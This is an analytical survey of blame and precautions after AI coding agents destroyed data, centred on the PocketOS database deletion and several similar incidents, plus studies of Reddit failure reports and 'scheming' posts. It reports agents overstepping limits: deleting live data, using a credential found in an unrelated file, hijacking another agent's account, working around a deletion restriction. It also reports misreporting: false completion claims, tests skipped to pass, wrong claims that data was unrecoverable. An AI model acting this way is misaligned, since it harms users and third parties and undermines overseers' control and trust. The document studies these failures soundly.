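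The best argument for such a law is that liability encourages care. In its analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee reasons that people who may have to pay for harm have a reason to prevent it, and that immunity removes this reason. The risk of paying damages gives a company a motive to test its product, but an AI has no money to lose. The committee presents this as a general principle of negligence law and cites no evidence about how users of AI behave. It also knew of no defendant who had won by blaming the AI, so the law may have barred a defense that did not work anyway.

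Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about what an AI did. Such evidence can matter, for example if the harm was unforeseeable or another party was partly at fault. The enacted law expressly allows evidence about causation and foreseeability, so a defendant can still argue that nobody could have expected the damage. This leaves some of the responsibility gap in place.

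Carro and Lagnado see their results as evidence against the responsibility gap, since participants held the developer responsible even when the AI had chosen to hack the bank. The results show that the public is willing to blame humans for what an autonomous AI does, but they don't settle whether those humans deserve the blame, which is the philosophical question. Someone who believes in the gap could reply that participants blamed the developer because they wanted a person to blame.

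The same incident can justify both the worry about crumple zones and the worry about escape. A company can claim that its agent acted autonomously and also that the user should have supervised it. If people accept both claims, they blame the user instead of the company.

### From blame to care

Blame can make a user careless only if she sees her agent as an actor, expects others to blame it for any harm, feels less answerable herself and then checks its work less. Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that people blame an AI more when it makes its own choices. The evidence for the later steps is much weaker.

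People can blame an AI more without blaming its user less. Joo found that humans received less blame only when participants had to divide a fixed total, and in that case participants blamed the company less, not the team in charge of the AI. In the experiment on the "AI employee" label, some managers took less personal accountability and caught fewer errors, but the experiment could not show that one caused the other.

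Participants in the studies by Carro and Lagnado, Joo, and Nguyen also judged strangers in stories. They supervised nothing, had nothing to lose and already knew that the AI had done harm. A user deciding whether to check an agent's work doesn't know whether anything will go wrong and may not be thinking about blame at all. None of these researchers asked people who they thought others would blame if their own agent caused damage.

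People may also be more willing to blame an AI for their own mistakes than for a stranger's. Joo cites a 2024 article by Dong and Bocian whose title reports that people attribute responsibility to AI "for their own but not others' transgressions". If that holds for AI agents, studies that use stories about someone else, such as Henry Brown, underestimate how easily users excuse themselves. The drone study avoids this problem because its participants judged their own part in a crash, but it varied how much choice they had, not whether they saw the AI as a tool or an actor.

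Fear of blame could make a user more careful, especially if she knows that courts will not accept her agent as an excuse. It could also lead her to protect herself instead of the people her agent might harm, for example by asking a colleague to sign off too. Blame is also only one reason to be careful. If a bookkeeper's agent scrambles her receipts, she will have to sort them out again whoever is at fault. Expecting the AI to take the blame should matter more when someone else bears the loss, such as a client whose tax return is wrong.

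## Deleted databases and the apologies that followed

On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Much of the harm fell on those firms, which had no say in how PocketOS used its agent. The founder published the agent's written admission of fault, but he, the hosting company, reporters and strangers on a forum disagreed about who was to blame. Their accounts, and those of five similar incidents, are evidence about missing precautions and about blame, but weak evidence about users' folk theories, because nobody had asked the users beforehand what they thought an agent was.

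### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The founder, Jer Crane, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X the next day. He was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems.

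To do that, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that gives a program access to an account, as a password does for a person. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that he had no idea it could also delete storage. The agent sent a single command to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give Railway instructions. Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, in nine seconds by Crane's account.

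The volume held the live customer data. Railway stored the volume's backups inside it, so those disappeared too, and the most recent backup Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

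Railway restored the data on Sunday. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team did so 30 minutes after he and Crane got in touch (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway had offsite copies for disasters such as a fire in a data center. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that a three-month gap remained, but this probably comes from Crane's first post, which he wrote before the recovery. Railway says the customer has all its data back.

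Before any of that, Crane had asked the agent why it deleted the volume. The agent began its answer with what looks like one of its instructions, "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, without checking whether the live system used the same volume. It told Crane that "you never asked me to delete anything" and listed its failures under the words "I violated every principle I was given".

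### Which credential, and whose agent?

Later reports got some of this wrong. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, an article on the programming site Coder Legion, writes that the agent found a key to Amazon's cloud service, deleted the database and then searched for the backups. But Crane and Railway both describe a Railway token and print the same command, which deletes one volume. The agent never had to look for the backups. The difference affects which precautions would have worked. A recent copy kept outside that volume would have survived this deletion, but an agent that searches for backups could delete any copy it can reach.

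Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a token's access. Crane writes that they couldn't, so every token was "effectively root", meaning it gave full control. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or one project, and that this token had the widest access available. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make clear which kind to pick. In either account, Crane didn't know that the token could delete everything.

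Reporters also confused the companies. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, describes Cursor as "operated by Anthropic", and Leib calls it Railway's code editor. Anysphere, a San Francisco startup, made Cursor (WTOP, *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion*, 2026), and Anthropic made only the model. SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere in August, almost four months after the deletion. Four parties could therefore have taken precautions: PocketOS, Anysphere, Anthropic and Railway.

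### Seven missing precautions

| Precaution | Who could have taken it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the token where the agent can't read it | PocketOS | The token was in a file on the user's machine |
| Use a token with less access | PocketOS and Railway | Railway did not make the token's powers clear |
| Approve commands before they run | PocketOS and Cursor | Crane's post doesn't mention his approval settings |
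| Block destructive commands in the software | Cursor | Cursor advertised guardrails of this kind, but nothing blocked the command |
| Train the model to ask before it deletes anything | Anthropic | The model sent the command without asking |
| Delay deletions so that people can undo them | Railway | Railway's dashboard had a 48-hour delay, but its API did not |
| Keep a recent backup somewhere else | PocketOS and Railway | PocketOS had a three-month-old backup, and Railway's offsite copies later restored the data |

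Most of these precautions would each have been enough to prevent the loss or make it easy to reverse. Each party could therefore correctly point to something another party had neglected. Checking the finished work would not have helped.

The biggest gap in the story is how the approval settings were configured. Crane submitted his post to the forum Hacker News and answered critics as jeremyccrane in the thread *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*. There, the user wk_end wrote that Cursor asks before it runs external commands unless someone has clicked something like "Always Allow". If so, somebody at PocketOS either approved the deletion or had earlier let such commands run without approval.

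Crane had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration, and he thought the token could only manage domains. He was mistaken about Railway, and he could have made that mistake whether he saw the agent as a tool or as an actor. Still, someone who firmly saw the agent as an actor might have been more likely to search her files for stray credentials, because she would expect it to look for a way around an obstacle.

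The rules gave less protection than they seemed to. Crane concluded that such instructions "are advisory, not enforcing", and Feng and colleagues found the same weakness in some companion and assistant software.

### Whom people blamed

Crane asked readers to see the incident as a failure by Cursor and Railway and a failure of backup design. He did not list PocketOS, and he left Anthropic's responsibility for a later post. On Hacker News he wrote, "We followed all Cursor rules," and said they had trusted a widely used company's backups.

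In a statement to ABC News, Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token. The phrase implies that the agent was the customer's and that it did wrong, although Cooper also acknowledged that Railway's older API endpoint had lacked the delay. Abdelwahab described the agent as both an actor and a tool in a single paragraph, writing that it "decided that deletion was a reasonable step" and then that a "next word predictor machine" will do what such machines do. According to The Deep Dive, neither Anthropic nor the makers of Cursor had commented publicly when its report came out.

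The comments on Hacker News, from April 26, include almost every possible answer:

- lmf4lol wrote that "the blame is entirely on the author", who had chosen to run agents without checking how Railway worked.
- hu3 was most annoyed that deleting a volume at Railway also deletes its backups, and thought this "was bound to happen, AI or not".
- 59nadir complained that Crane barely mentioned the model, which was "the one that issued the tool call".
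- insensible called it a big miss by the human operators, but thought that companies charging for AI connections must also protect customers from disaster.
- amluto wrote that humans can be accountable for their actions and AI agents cannot. Crane replied, "Yep."

These are individual opinions, and a thread of people who chose to comment can't show how common any of them was.

Other writers also divided the blame. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* criticizes Railway for issuing such powerful tokens and Crane for storing one in his code. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* blames the loss partly on a decision to give an agent access to production code, meaning code for the live system that customers use. Crane describes no such decision. The agent found a token he had saved for another purpose, and it deleted data, not code. But he had let an agent run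 on a machine where it could read that token, which in effect gave it access to the production system.

Two public registers of AI incidents also put the parties into categories. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* lists Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as developers of the system, and PocketOS and Crane as its deployers. It also lists PocketOS among the victims. It includes Railway's API among the systems involved but doesn't list Railway as a responsible organization. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision", which is the wording someone who sees AI as an actor would use.

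Commenters with different ideas of what an agent is sometimes recommended the same precautions. oytis compared agents to a slot machine and advised running them in a sandbox with as few privileges as possible. filoleg agreed with a reply on X that compared the agent to a junior developer, and wrote that no individual should be able to change a live system directly. Both would have kept the agent away from the database. They gave this advice after an accident, though, and people may be less strict on their own computers. Another commenter, cortesoft, thought people struggle most with judging when to expect ordinary software and when to expect something closer to a human mind.

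### Five other deletions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an app with an agent from the coding company Replit. He posted on X that he had declared a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent had access to the live database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and as many companies, and deleted it anyway. The agent told him the data could not be restored, but he restored it with Replit's rollback feature. He blamed Replit, and its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and apologized.

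**OpenClaw, February 2026.** Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, gave OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her own computer, access to her email. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and to wait for her approval, but it started deleting messages without waiting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. By her account, her inbox was so large that the software had to condense the earlier conversation, and her instruction to wait was lost. Messages in an archive or trash folder can usually be restored, so this was probably the least damaging of the six cases. Yue blamed herself and called it a rookie mistake. She had come to trust the agent because it had handled a small test inbox well for weeks.

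**48,000 files, September 2026.** The only source for this case is a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so the details are allegations. The fullest report is InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026). A developer was using Claude Code to repair software that analyzes stock options. He told it to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of eleven jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the test copy, which contained 614 Windows junctions (folders that point to another location) leading to the originals.

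While cleaning up the old copy, the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and followed them. It deleted about 55,500 files. Some 7,300 of these should have been deleted, but the other 48,218 were the developer's working files. It also destroyed the history stored in Git, the system that tracks versions of code. Git could still list thousands of file names, but their contents were lost. Claude Code then told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something.

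Reddit users told him to use Git and keep a copy elsewhere. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* also reports criticism of his lack of remote backups. He did have a Git repository, but the same deletion could have reached it, much as PocketOS's backups were inside the volume they were meant to protect. InternetUA quotes a "verdict of the community" that he had ignored basic good practice, but a bot that summarizes Reddit discussions wrote it, so it is weak evidence of what the 1,400 replies said.

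**A Swedish television season, October 2026.** According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, someone gave an agent access to a production server and it wiped the finished season. The program lost months of editing and could not air. Tom's Hardware qualifies the claim with "reportedly" and calls the agent "unsupervised", which directs attention to the people who should have been watching it.

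In November 2026, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Claude had been told only to renumber pages, but it had enough access to delete the files. It took the blame, writing that it had deleted them "through my own carelessness".

In at least three of these five cases, the user had given an instruction that should have prevented the damage: Lemkin's freeze, Yue's request to wait, and the developer's order to leave the originals alone. Both folk theories make such an instruction seem sufficient, because people expect a tool to do what its user sets it to do and a good colleague to do what she has agreed to do. The instructions failed for different reasons. Yue's apparently dropped out of the text the model was working from. The developer's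 may have remained there throughout, since an agent that mistakes a pointer for a folder can delete the originals while trying to delete the copy. Only a limit outside the model, such as an account without permission to change the originals, would have prevented both failures.

### "Rogue", "confessed" and "apologized"

Many headlines described the agent as an actor, such as Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* and HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*. Going rogue means abandoning an allegiance, confessing means admitting to knowingly doing wrong, and apologizing means accepting responsibility for it. Each term implies that the agent understood its duty at the time.

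Some of the statements reported as apologies were not apologies. Mallett reported that the agent "apologized afterwards", but the answer Crane published doesn't include "sorry" or anything like it. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, also says that Claude Code apologized in the case of the 48,000 files, but the sentences InternetUA quotes are a warning to stop and read. Tom's Hardware's headline about the professor uses both "rogue" and "accidentally", which do not fit together well. An agent that misunderstands a request to renumber pages has made an error, which is no reason to suppose that it rebelled.

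Other writers described agents as a hazard. On Hacker News, ilovefrog advised readers, "Don't give your agents destructive access to your production databases". maxbond called agents "landmines". People who talk this way don't have to decide whether an agent has goals. Whether it is willful or faulty, they can assume that it will eventually do anything it can do, and limit what it can do.

Coverage of the 48,000 deleted files described the AI both as a tool and as an actor, and some of it suggested the user had been foolish. Two days before publishing Fadilpašić's article, TechRadar ran *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, which has a hazard warning in its headline and "an agent going rogue" in its text. Fadilpašić's subtitle implies that the user was foolish by calling the loss a case of "FAFO", slang for taking a stupid risk and suffering the consequences. SC Media UK and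 the French site Developpez.com both identified the junctions as the cause. Developpez.com's *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* adds that the agent had written the faulty clean-up script itself. It uses the conditional "aurait supprimé", which in French journalism marks an unconfirmed report.

These descriptions suggest different remedies. A reader who learns that an agent went rogue may look for a more obedient one, as though the fault lay in that agent's character. Crane warned against this by stressing that he had used the most capable model available. A reader who learns about the junctions can check her own folders for them, but might feel safe if she doesn't use Windows. The warning about access covers the most cases, including faults nobody has found yet.

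It is unknown whether readers act on any of this, because nobody has tested these headlines on people about to set up an agent. Hou and colleagues found that humanlike wording had little or no effect on readers' views about AI. Readers also can't learn much about writers from these words. Crane described the agent as an actor that "decided" and "confessed", but he treated it as a hazard when he asked for limited tokens, separate backups and confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself.

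### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

Crane presented the agent's answer as proof, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised skepticism about the details because some came from the chatbot.

A language model composes an answer from the text it has available. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, that text presumably included its instructions, the command it had sent, the result and his question. That is enough to write a plausible explanation, whether or not it is true. The Hacker News user jayd16 argued that another model, or a person, could read the same record and produce an account that was "just as fictional".

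Crane could check parts of the answer: he knew that he hadn't asked for a deletion, and the command is on record. But he couldn't check the most interesting claim, that the agent had assumed the deletion would stay within the staging environment. It may be true. A note of that assumption, written before the agent sent the command, would be better evidence than the later answer, because the model could not have made it up to explain a deletion that hadn't happened yet. Even then, as several commenters pointed out, the reasoning a model writes down doesn't always match what produced its output.

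The agent also overstated its guilt in its answer. The one rule it quoted in full forbids destructive Git commands that the user hasn't requested, but the agent had used Railway's API, not Git. It argued that deleting a volume is worse than anything the rule mentions, which is a fair reading of the rule's purpose, but then it wrote that it had violated "every principle". An angry question invites this kind of answer. Crane took the answer as an admission that the agent had broken clear rules, though it also suggests that the rules didn't clearly cover the deletion.

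Lemkin's case shows how harmful it can be to believe an agent's account. His agent was wrong that the data couldn't be recovered, a claim he could test, and he got the data back only because he tried.

vidarh and XenophileJKO raised reasonable objections to dismissing these explanations altogether. vidarh noted that people also invent reasons for what they did, citing Roger Sperry's research on patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons had separated, and thought that a model's answer can still help identify what in its instructions set off the behavior. XenophileJKO cited Anthropic's experiments on introspection, in which models could sometimes detect a concept that researchers had planted in their internal activity. However, the models often failed, and detecting a planted concept is much simpler than explaining a deletion.

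An agent's explanation can be a useful lead. An investigator could rerun the PocketOS task many times in a harmless copy of the system, labeling the volume "production" in half of the runs. If the agent deleted the labeled volume much less often, that would support its claim that it had guessed wrong. If the label made no difference, the claim would probably be false, even if the agent had sounded contrite.

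When a person apologizes, she signals that she shares the other's view of what went wrong and will act differently, and other people can hold her to that. The commenter pierrekin, who considered it pointless to ask a model for its reasons, admitted, "I still feel an urge to try and rebuild trust with a machine". Another commenter, heelix, described a junior developer who became extremely careful after wiping every environment at a company. heelix doubted that an AI would learn anything from the same mistake. After Yue's agent deleted her mail, it wrote a new rule about asking for approval into its memory file. That might help, but the rule is another written instruction, and one of those had just failed to prevent the deletion. A user who becomes less careful because her agent sounds sorry would be trusting a commitment that nothing enforces.

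### What changed afterwards

Railway made the clearest changes. Deletions through its API now take effect after 48 hours, as they already did in its dashboard, and it also delays the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab also promised to review how customers choose a token's level of access. Replit said it would automatically separate development databases from live ones, make data easier to restore, and add a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

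Crane had asked for more, including confirmation of every destructive action by text message, email or typing the volume's name. On Hacker News, gus_massa objected that if an API only required the word DELETE, a chatbot would send it. easton described a stronger version at Amazon's cloud service, where a user can protect a resource and must then send a separate request to remove the protection before deleting it. An agent could send that request too, unless its credentials forbid it. A delay is harder to defeat because it gives a person time to notice the command, whoever or whatever sent it.

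The users changed less, judging by their public statements. Four days after the deletion, Crane told ABC News that he was "still extremely bullish on AI" and would keep using it every day. He added that people don't fully understand the risks, "because I thought we were protected". Users can take more care while continuing to use agents, but knowing about an incident doesn't guarantee that they will. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who had heard of an incident were more likely to approve actions without close review.

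## What thousands of posts about agent failures show

News reports cover a few dramatic failures, but researchers have collected thousands of public posts about agent failures and sorted them by what went wrong. These collections show which kinds of failure happen and what some users did afterwards, but they can't show how often agents fail or how many users are careless. None of the researchers asked the posters what they thought an agent was.

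### Complaints on Reddit

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts by 82,951 users, written between January 2025 and June 2026. The posts came from eight forums, with more than half from two of them, one about Claude and one about running language models on one's own computer.

The researchers looked for delegation failures, in which an agent carries out a task in a way the user didn't expect. An example is an agent that rewrites a document when the user wanted only advice. An agent that can't solve a coding problem doesn't count. The researchers drew up a first list of categories from 120 posts, then had a language model search larger samples for anything the list had missed. This gave them 23 categories in seven groups.

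The model then sorted the whole collection and found failures in 4,367 posts (2.7%). Some posts described several, which brought the total to 6,623 instances. In a test on 95 posts that two researchers had also labeled, nearly everything the model flagged was correct (average precision 0.95), but it missed about a third of what they had found (average recall 0.66), so the collection probably contains more failures than it counted.

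| What the agent did | Share of instances | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ran too long, cost too much or stopped early | 29.0% | It kept running in a loop without making progress |
| Departed from instructions or a plan | 26.8% | The user approved a plan and it did something else |
| Gave a false account | 17.3% | It reported finishing work on 15 files but had left one undone |
| Misjudged the limits of its authority | 15.7% | It took a serious step without asking |
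| Behaved badly in conversation | 6.8% | It gave wrong answers with great confidence |
| Exposed information | 2.5% | It revealed customers' names and reservation times |
| Passed a check but missed the point | 1.9% | It got failing tests to "pass" by skipping them |

Most of these failures would not make the news. The largest category, with 15.4% of instances, was agents that kept running without making progress.

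Because Mittal and colleagues defined failure by what users expected, the complaints contain some hints about how users thought of the agent. One user of GitHub Copilot complained, in the researchers' paraphrase, that a human co-developer "would pause and ask". This user seems to have judged the agent as a colleague. But a complaint that an agent ignored an instruction could come from someone who expected a tool to obey or a colleague to cooperate. The researchers did not sort posts by what users thought the agent was.

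### What users did next

In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people, nearly all of them frequent users of agents. Each person read about five of the 23 categories and said whether they had experienced each failure, how serious and how noticeable it was, and what they would do about it.

Among people who had experienced the failure themselves, the most common long-term response was to change the agent's instructions (36% of responses). They tended to suggest changing permissions when an agent had overstepped its authority, and checking the work by hand when it had given a false account or gamed a test. New instructions are a weak precaution, as the deletions that made the news showed.

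People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing permissions, while those who had experienced one more often suggested new instructions and manual checks. Those with experience also rated failures as less serious and were more willing to keep delegating. They may have learned that the failures are manageable. Or people who found the failures unbearable may have stopped using agents, and so been missing from a survey of frequent users.

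People could respond carefully even to a failure they gave a low rating for seriousness. One participant rated a failure only "slightly serious" but discarded everything the agent had changed, redid the fix by hand and made a habit of reading every diff instead of trusting the agent's summary. These are all descriptions of what people did or would do, and nobody observed whether the new habits lasted.

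### What two communities mean by control

In *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) compared two Reddit forums that became active on January 30, 2026. One is for people who run the agent OpenClaw, and the other is about Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and vote while humans mostly watch. The data cover about a week, through February 6, and include 350 threads from the first forum and 348 from the second.

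The researchers sorted the threads into three topics with a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together. One analyst then gave each topic a theme, such as human control or security.

People on both forums talked about human control, but Shi and DiFranzo conclude that the two groups meant different things by it. People on the OpenClaw forum meant guardrails that determine what an agent may run, with which permissions, and how its actions can be reversed. For people on the Moltbook forum, control was about legitimacy, meaning whose words an agent's posts are, how far to believe them, and who is accountable for them.

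This contrast resembles the one between the tool view and the actor view, but the match is poor. An OpenClaw user may restrict an agent because she thinks it will make bad choices, which is the actor view. A Moltbook reader may ask who is responsible for a post because he suspects that a human told the agent what to write, which is close to the tool view. The products also pose different risks, since OpenClaw can delete its user's email, while an agent on Moltbook mostly publishes text. Someone with one view of AI could therefore reasonably worry about permissions on the OpenClaw forum and identity on the Moltbook forum.

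The figures don't fit the researchers' conclusion well either. The topic model put 55% of the OpenClaw threads under human control, but 79% of the Moltbook threads under "reliability and execution risk", an odd label for a community concerned with legitimacy. None of the most common words in the three topics refers to failure. Those words do include "openclaw" and "moltbook", so the model may have separated the forums partly by product name. When Shi and DiFranzo modeled each forum separately and weighted posts by their votes, the leading theme on the Moltbook forum was security and privacy, which has more to do with guardrails. The two communities clearly discussed different things, but this isn't good evidence that they had different theories of AI.

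### Scheming or malfunction?

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for real cases of AI scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. This definition assumes that AI is an actor, because scheming requires a system to have goals that differ from those of the people it works for and to hide what it is doing.

The researchers searched X for posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. A post had to mention AI, include an image or a link to a chat, and contain either a term related to scheming or an expression of shock, fear or the like. They then narrowed the results in stages:

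1. The search returned 3,391,950 posts.
2. A language model removed those that were clearly irrelevant, leaving 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9, and 895 posts scored at least 5.
4. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

An incident could be counted without meeting the definition of scheming, because the researchers also included "scheming-related" behavior, which requires only misalignment or only covertness. A single action that departs from what the user wanted can count as misalignment. Of the 698 incidents, 516 had the lowest qualifying score, one scored 8, and none scored 9.

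Someone with the tool view would read many of the same posts as reports of malfunctions. In one, a coding agent told its user that it had saved files to disk when it had only kept them in the text it was working from, and the data disappeared when the software condensed that text. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list this as strategic deception. On the tool view, the model produced a sentence that usually follows a request to save a file, and nothing in the software checked whether the file existed. Either reading gives a user a reason to check the disk. In another post, a user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, and it deleted the contents of an entire drive, possibly because it ran a command on the wrong folder.

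Shaffer Shane and colleagues take this objection seriously. They told the scoring model to treat unclear cases as ordinary errors, and they acknowledge that poor understanding of instructions may explain the deleted databases better than a hidden goal does.

Other incidents are harder to describe as malfunctions. One agent lost access to the chat service Discord and took over another agent's account to keep posting. A restriction stopped another agent from deleting some files, so it found a deletion method that the restriction didn't cover. But these agents may have been pursuing an assigned task by means that nobody wanted, rather than secret goals of their own. That would fit Chai and Railton's description of agents that work out their own steps toward goals that people set.

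### One inbox, 112 posts

Of the 895 posts that passed the scoring stage, 112 were about a single event, the deletion of Summer Yue's email, and appeared over 17 days. The first account of an event like this draws comments, news stories and follow-up threads, and each can become another post in the collection. This story was especially easy to share because Yue works on AI alignment. The next most reported event, in which Claude deleted a user's home directory, produced 11 posts. Counting posts instead of events would make the first kind of accident seem ten times as common as the second.

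Shaffer Shane and colleagues merged duplicates by comparing the wording of posts, then by looking for the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. They reviewed every group of three or more posts by hand. In doing so, they separated six deletions by Claude that the software had wrongly combined. They also split five posts about Replit into five incidents, though two of the posts seem to describe the same deleted database and two others the same erased code. The fifth was a roundup of failures by several agents. The database deletion happened in July 2025, three months before the study period.

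Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. The researchers say agents may have become more inclined to scheme, but people may also have used agents more or reported incidents differently. Later figures don't suggest a steady rise. According to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an observatory with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute counted over 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double June's total. If the method stayed the same, incidents had fallen by June to well below the 319 counted in February and March.

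The OECD's incident register has an entry based on news coverage of the study's nearly 700 cases, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). The incident with Yue's inbox is therefore the subject of 112 posts, one of the study's 698 incidents, and part of the OECD entry. Adding up the totals from these sources would count it more than once.

### Fault in the setup

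In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) started with two public databases of AI incidents, which rely largely on media reports. They narrowed 3,754 records to 695 incidents in which an AI system failed the people who used or encountered it. They define agents broadly, and many of the incidents involve chatbots that only produced text. They classed 453 of the 695 as low autonomy because a person was involved in each contribution the system made.

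The researchers sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure across three stages: while the system works, when something goes wrong, and over time. An incident could involve more than one kind. In the most common kind, with 261 incidents, a system went beyond what the user understood she had delegated. In 224 incidents, people couldn't tell where information came from, and in 152, nobody noticed an error before it had further effects. The researchers relied on what the sources reported, without inferring what the system intended.

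The posts attribute the failures mainly to how people set up the system: how much it does between human checks, whether a person checks before any serious step, and whether someone can undo the result. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If it had only been allowed to report back, it would have produced a list. This explanation works whether the agent chose to buy the eggs or misread the request.

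The last two collections both include an incident in December 2025, when Amazon's coding agent Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. In Shaffer Shane and colleagues' account, Kiro decided it was best to delete and recreate an environment. Wang and colleagues add that Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve such changes. The accounts are compatible, but Amazon could fix the access problem described in the second without knowing why Kiro made its choice.

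A user can still be partly to blame when the setup is at fault. Someone who turns off approvals or connects a whole drive has chosen part of the setup, while the company that made the product chose the rest. More frequent checking doesn't always solve the problem. All 12 kinds of failure occurred at both low and high autonomy, and Wang and colleagues warn of approval fatigue.

Their conclusion is plausible but untested. They compared incidents involving different systems, rather than running the same model on the same task under two setups. Most of the high-autonomy incidents were also more recent, so newer technology may explain some of the differences between the two levels of autonomy.

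### Blaming an AI that may have been right

Users sometimes blame an AI for an error it may not have made. *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (He, 2026) analyzed 337 threads that mentioned AI on China's largest online forum for people with lymphoma and their caregivers. Most of the AI systems were chatbots that gave information and advice, so the threads concern trust in what an AI writes rather than in the actions it takes.

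In one thread, a chatbot had interpreted a patient's lab result as dangerously low, and the frightened patient asked the forum for help. Other members offered support and practical suggestions. One suggested that the AI had misread the report, but nobody checked. When He later examined the uploaded image, the value was abnormal enough to cause concern, and the AI did not appear to have misread it. That suggestion may have calmed the patient, but it could also have led someone to ignore a real warning.

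This was a single thread, and the forum's members didn't routinely blame AI. In 73% of threads, nobody who replied addressed the AI. In the 76 threads where someone had asked for help weighing conflicting sources, which nearly always included an AI's answer, the figure was 71%. Members also didn't give AI credit. In one case, a chatbot recommended a treatment that a doctor had advised against. Experienced members and later other doctors supported the treatment, but nobody in the thread mentioned that the AI had been right.

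These figures depend on one person's judgment, since Claude did the first coding and He reviewed it without a second coder. But the laboratory case alone shows the problem with counting accusations, because a researcher who tallied posts that blame an AI would have recorded the laboratory result as an AI error.

### Why posts can't give a failure rate

A failure becomes a post only if somebody notices it and decides to write about it:

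posts = tasks × failure rate × share noticed × share of those posted

Suppose people give agents a million tasks. In 1% of them, the agent gets stuck in a loop, and in 0.01% it deletes files the user needed. Users notice 90% of both failures, but they post about only one in a thousand of the loops they notice and one in ten of the deletions. Each kind of failure then produces nine posts, though loops are a hundred times as common. Researchers who see only the posts don't know how many tasks people gave the agents, how often each failure happened, or how often users noticed it and posted about it.

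Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 people which failures they had encountered, which let them test how well posts reflect experience. The ranking of failures on Reddit had almost no relation to the ranking by experience (a correlation of 0.03), though the ranking by experience is rough because few people rated each category. People's memories were also a poor guide to their experience. When the researchers asked for an example before showing them any, only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the relevant kind. None mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had experienced it.

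Posts may also miss some of the worst failures. The survey participants thought that more serious failures were harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories). People who do notice one may be unable to post about it because their work is confidential. Some posts also come from people with something to sell. The study of the lymphoma forum excluded 45 threads involving one account that kept promoting the same two AI tools.

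The search terms also affected the results. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched for words associated with scheming or alarm, so they were more likely to find a user who wrote that an agent had lied than one who calmly reported a bug in a clean-up script. Because the search favored people who write as if they hold the actor view, the collection can't show how many users actually hold it.

Rates of carelessness are even harder to estimate from posts, because people who took precautions are less likely to have a story to tell. Suppose agents delete folders belonging to 1,000 users, 900 of whom have a backup. If 1% of the users with a backup post about the deletion and 50% of those without one do, 9 posts will come from the first group and 50 from the second. About 85% of the people posting will have had no backup, compared with 10% of the people affected. A reader who relied on those posts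 would conclude that most people who use agents don't back up their files.

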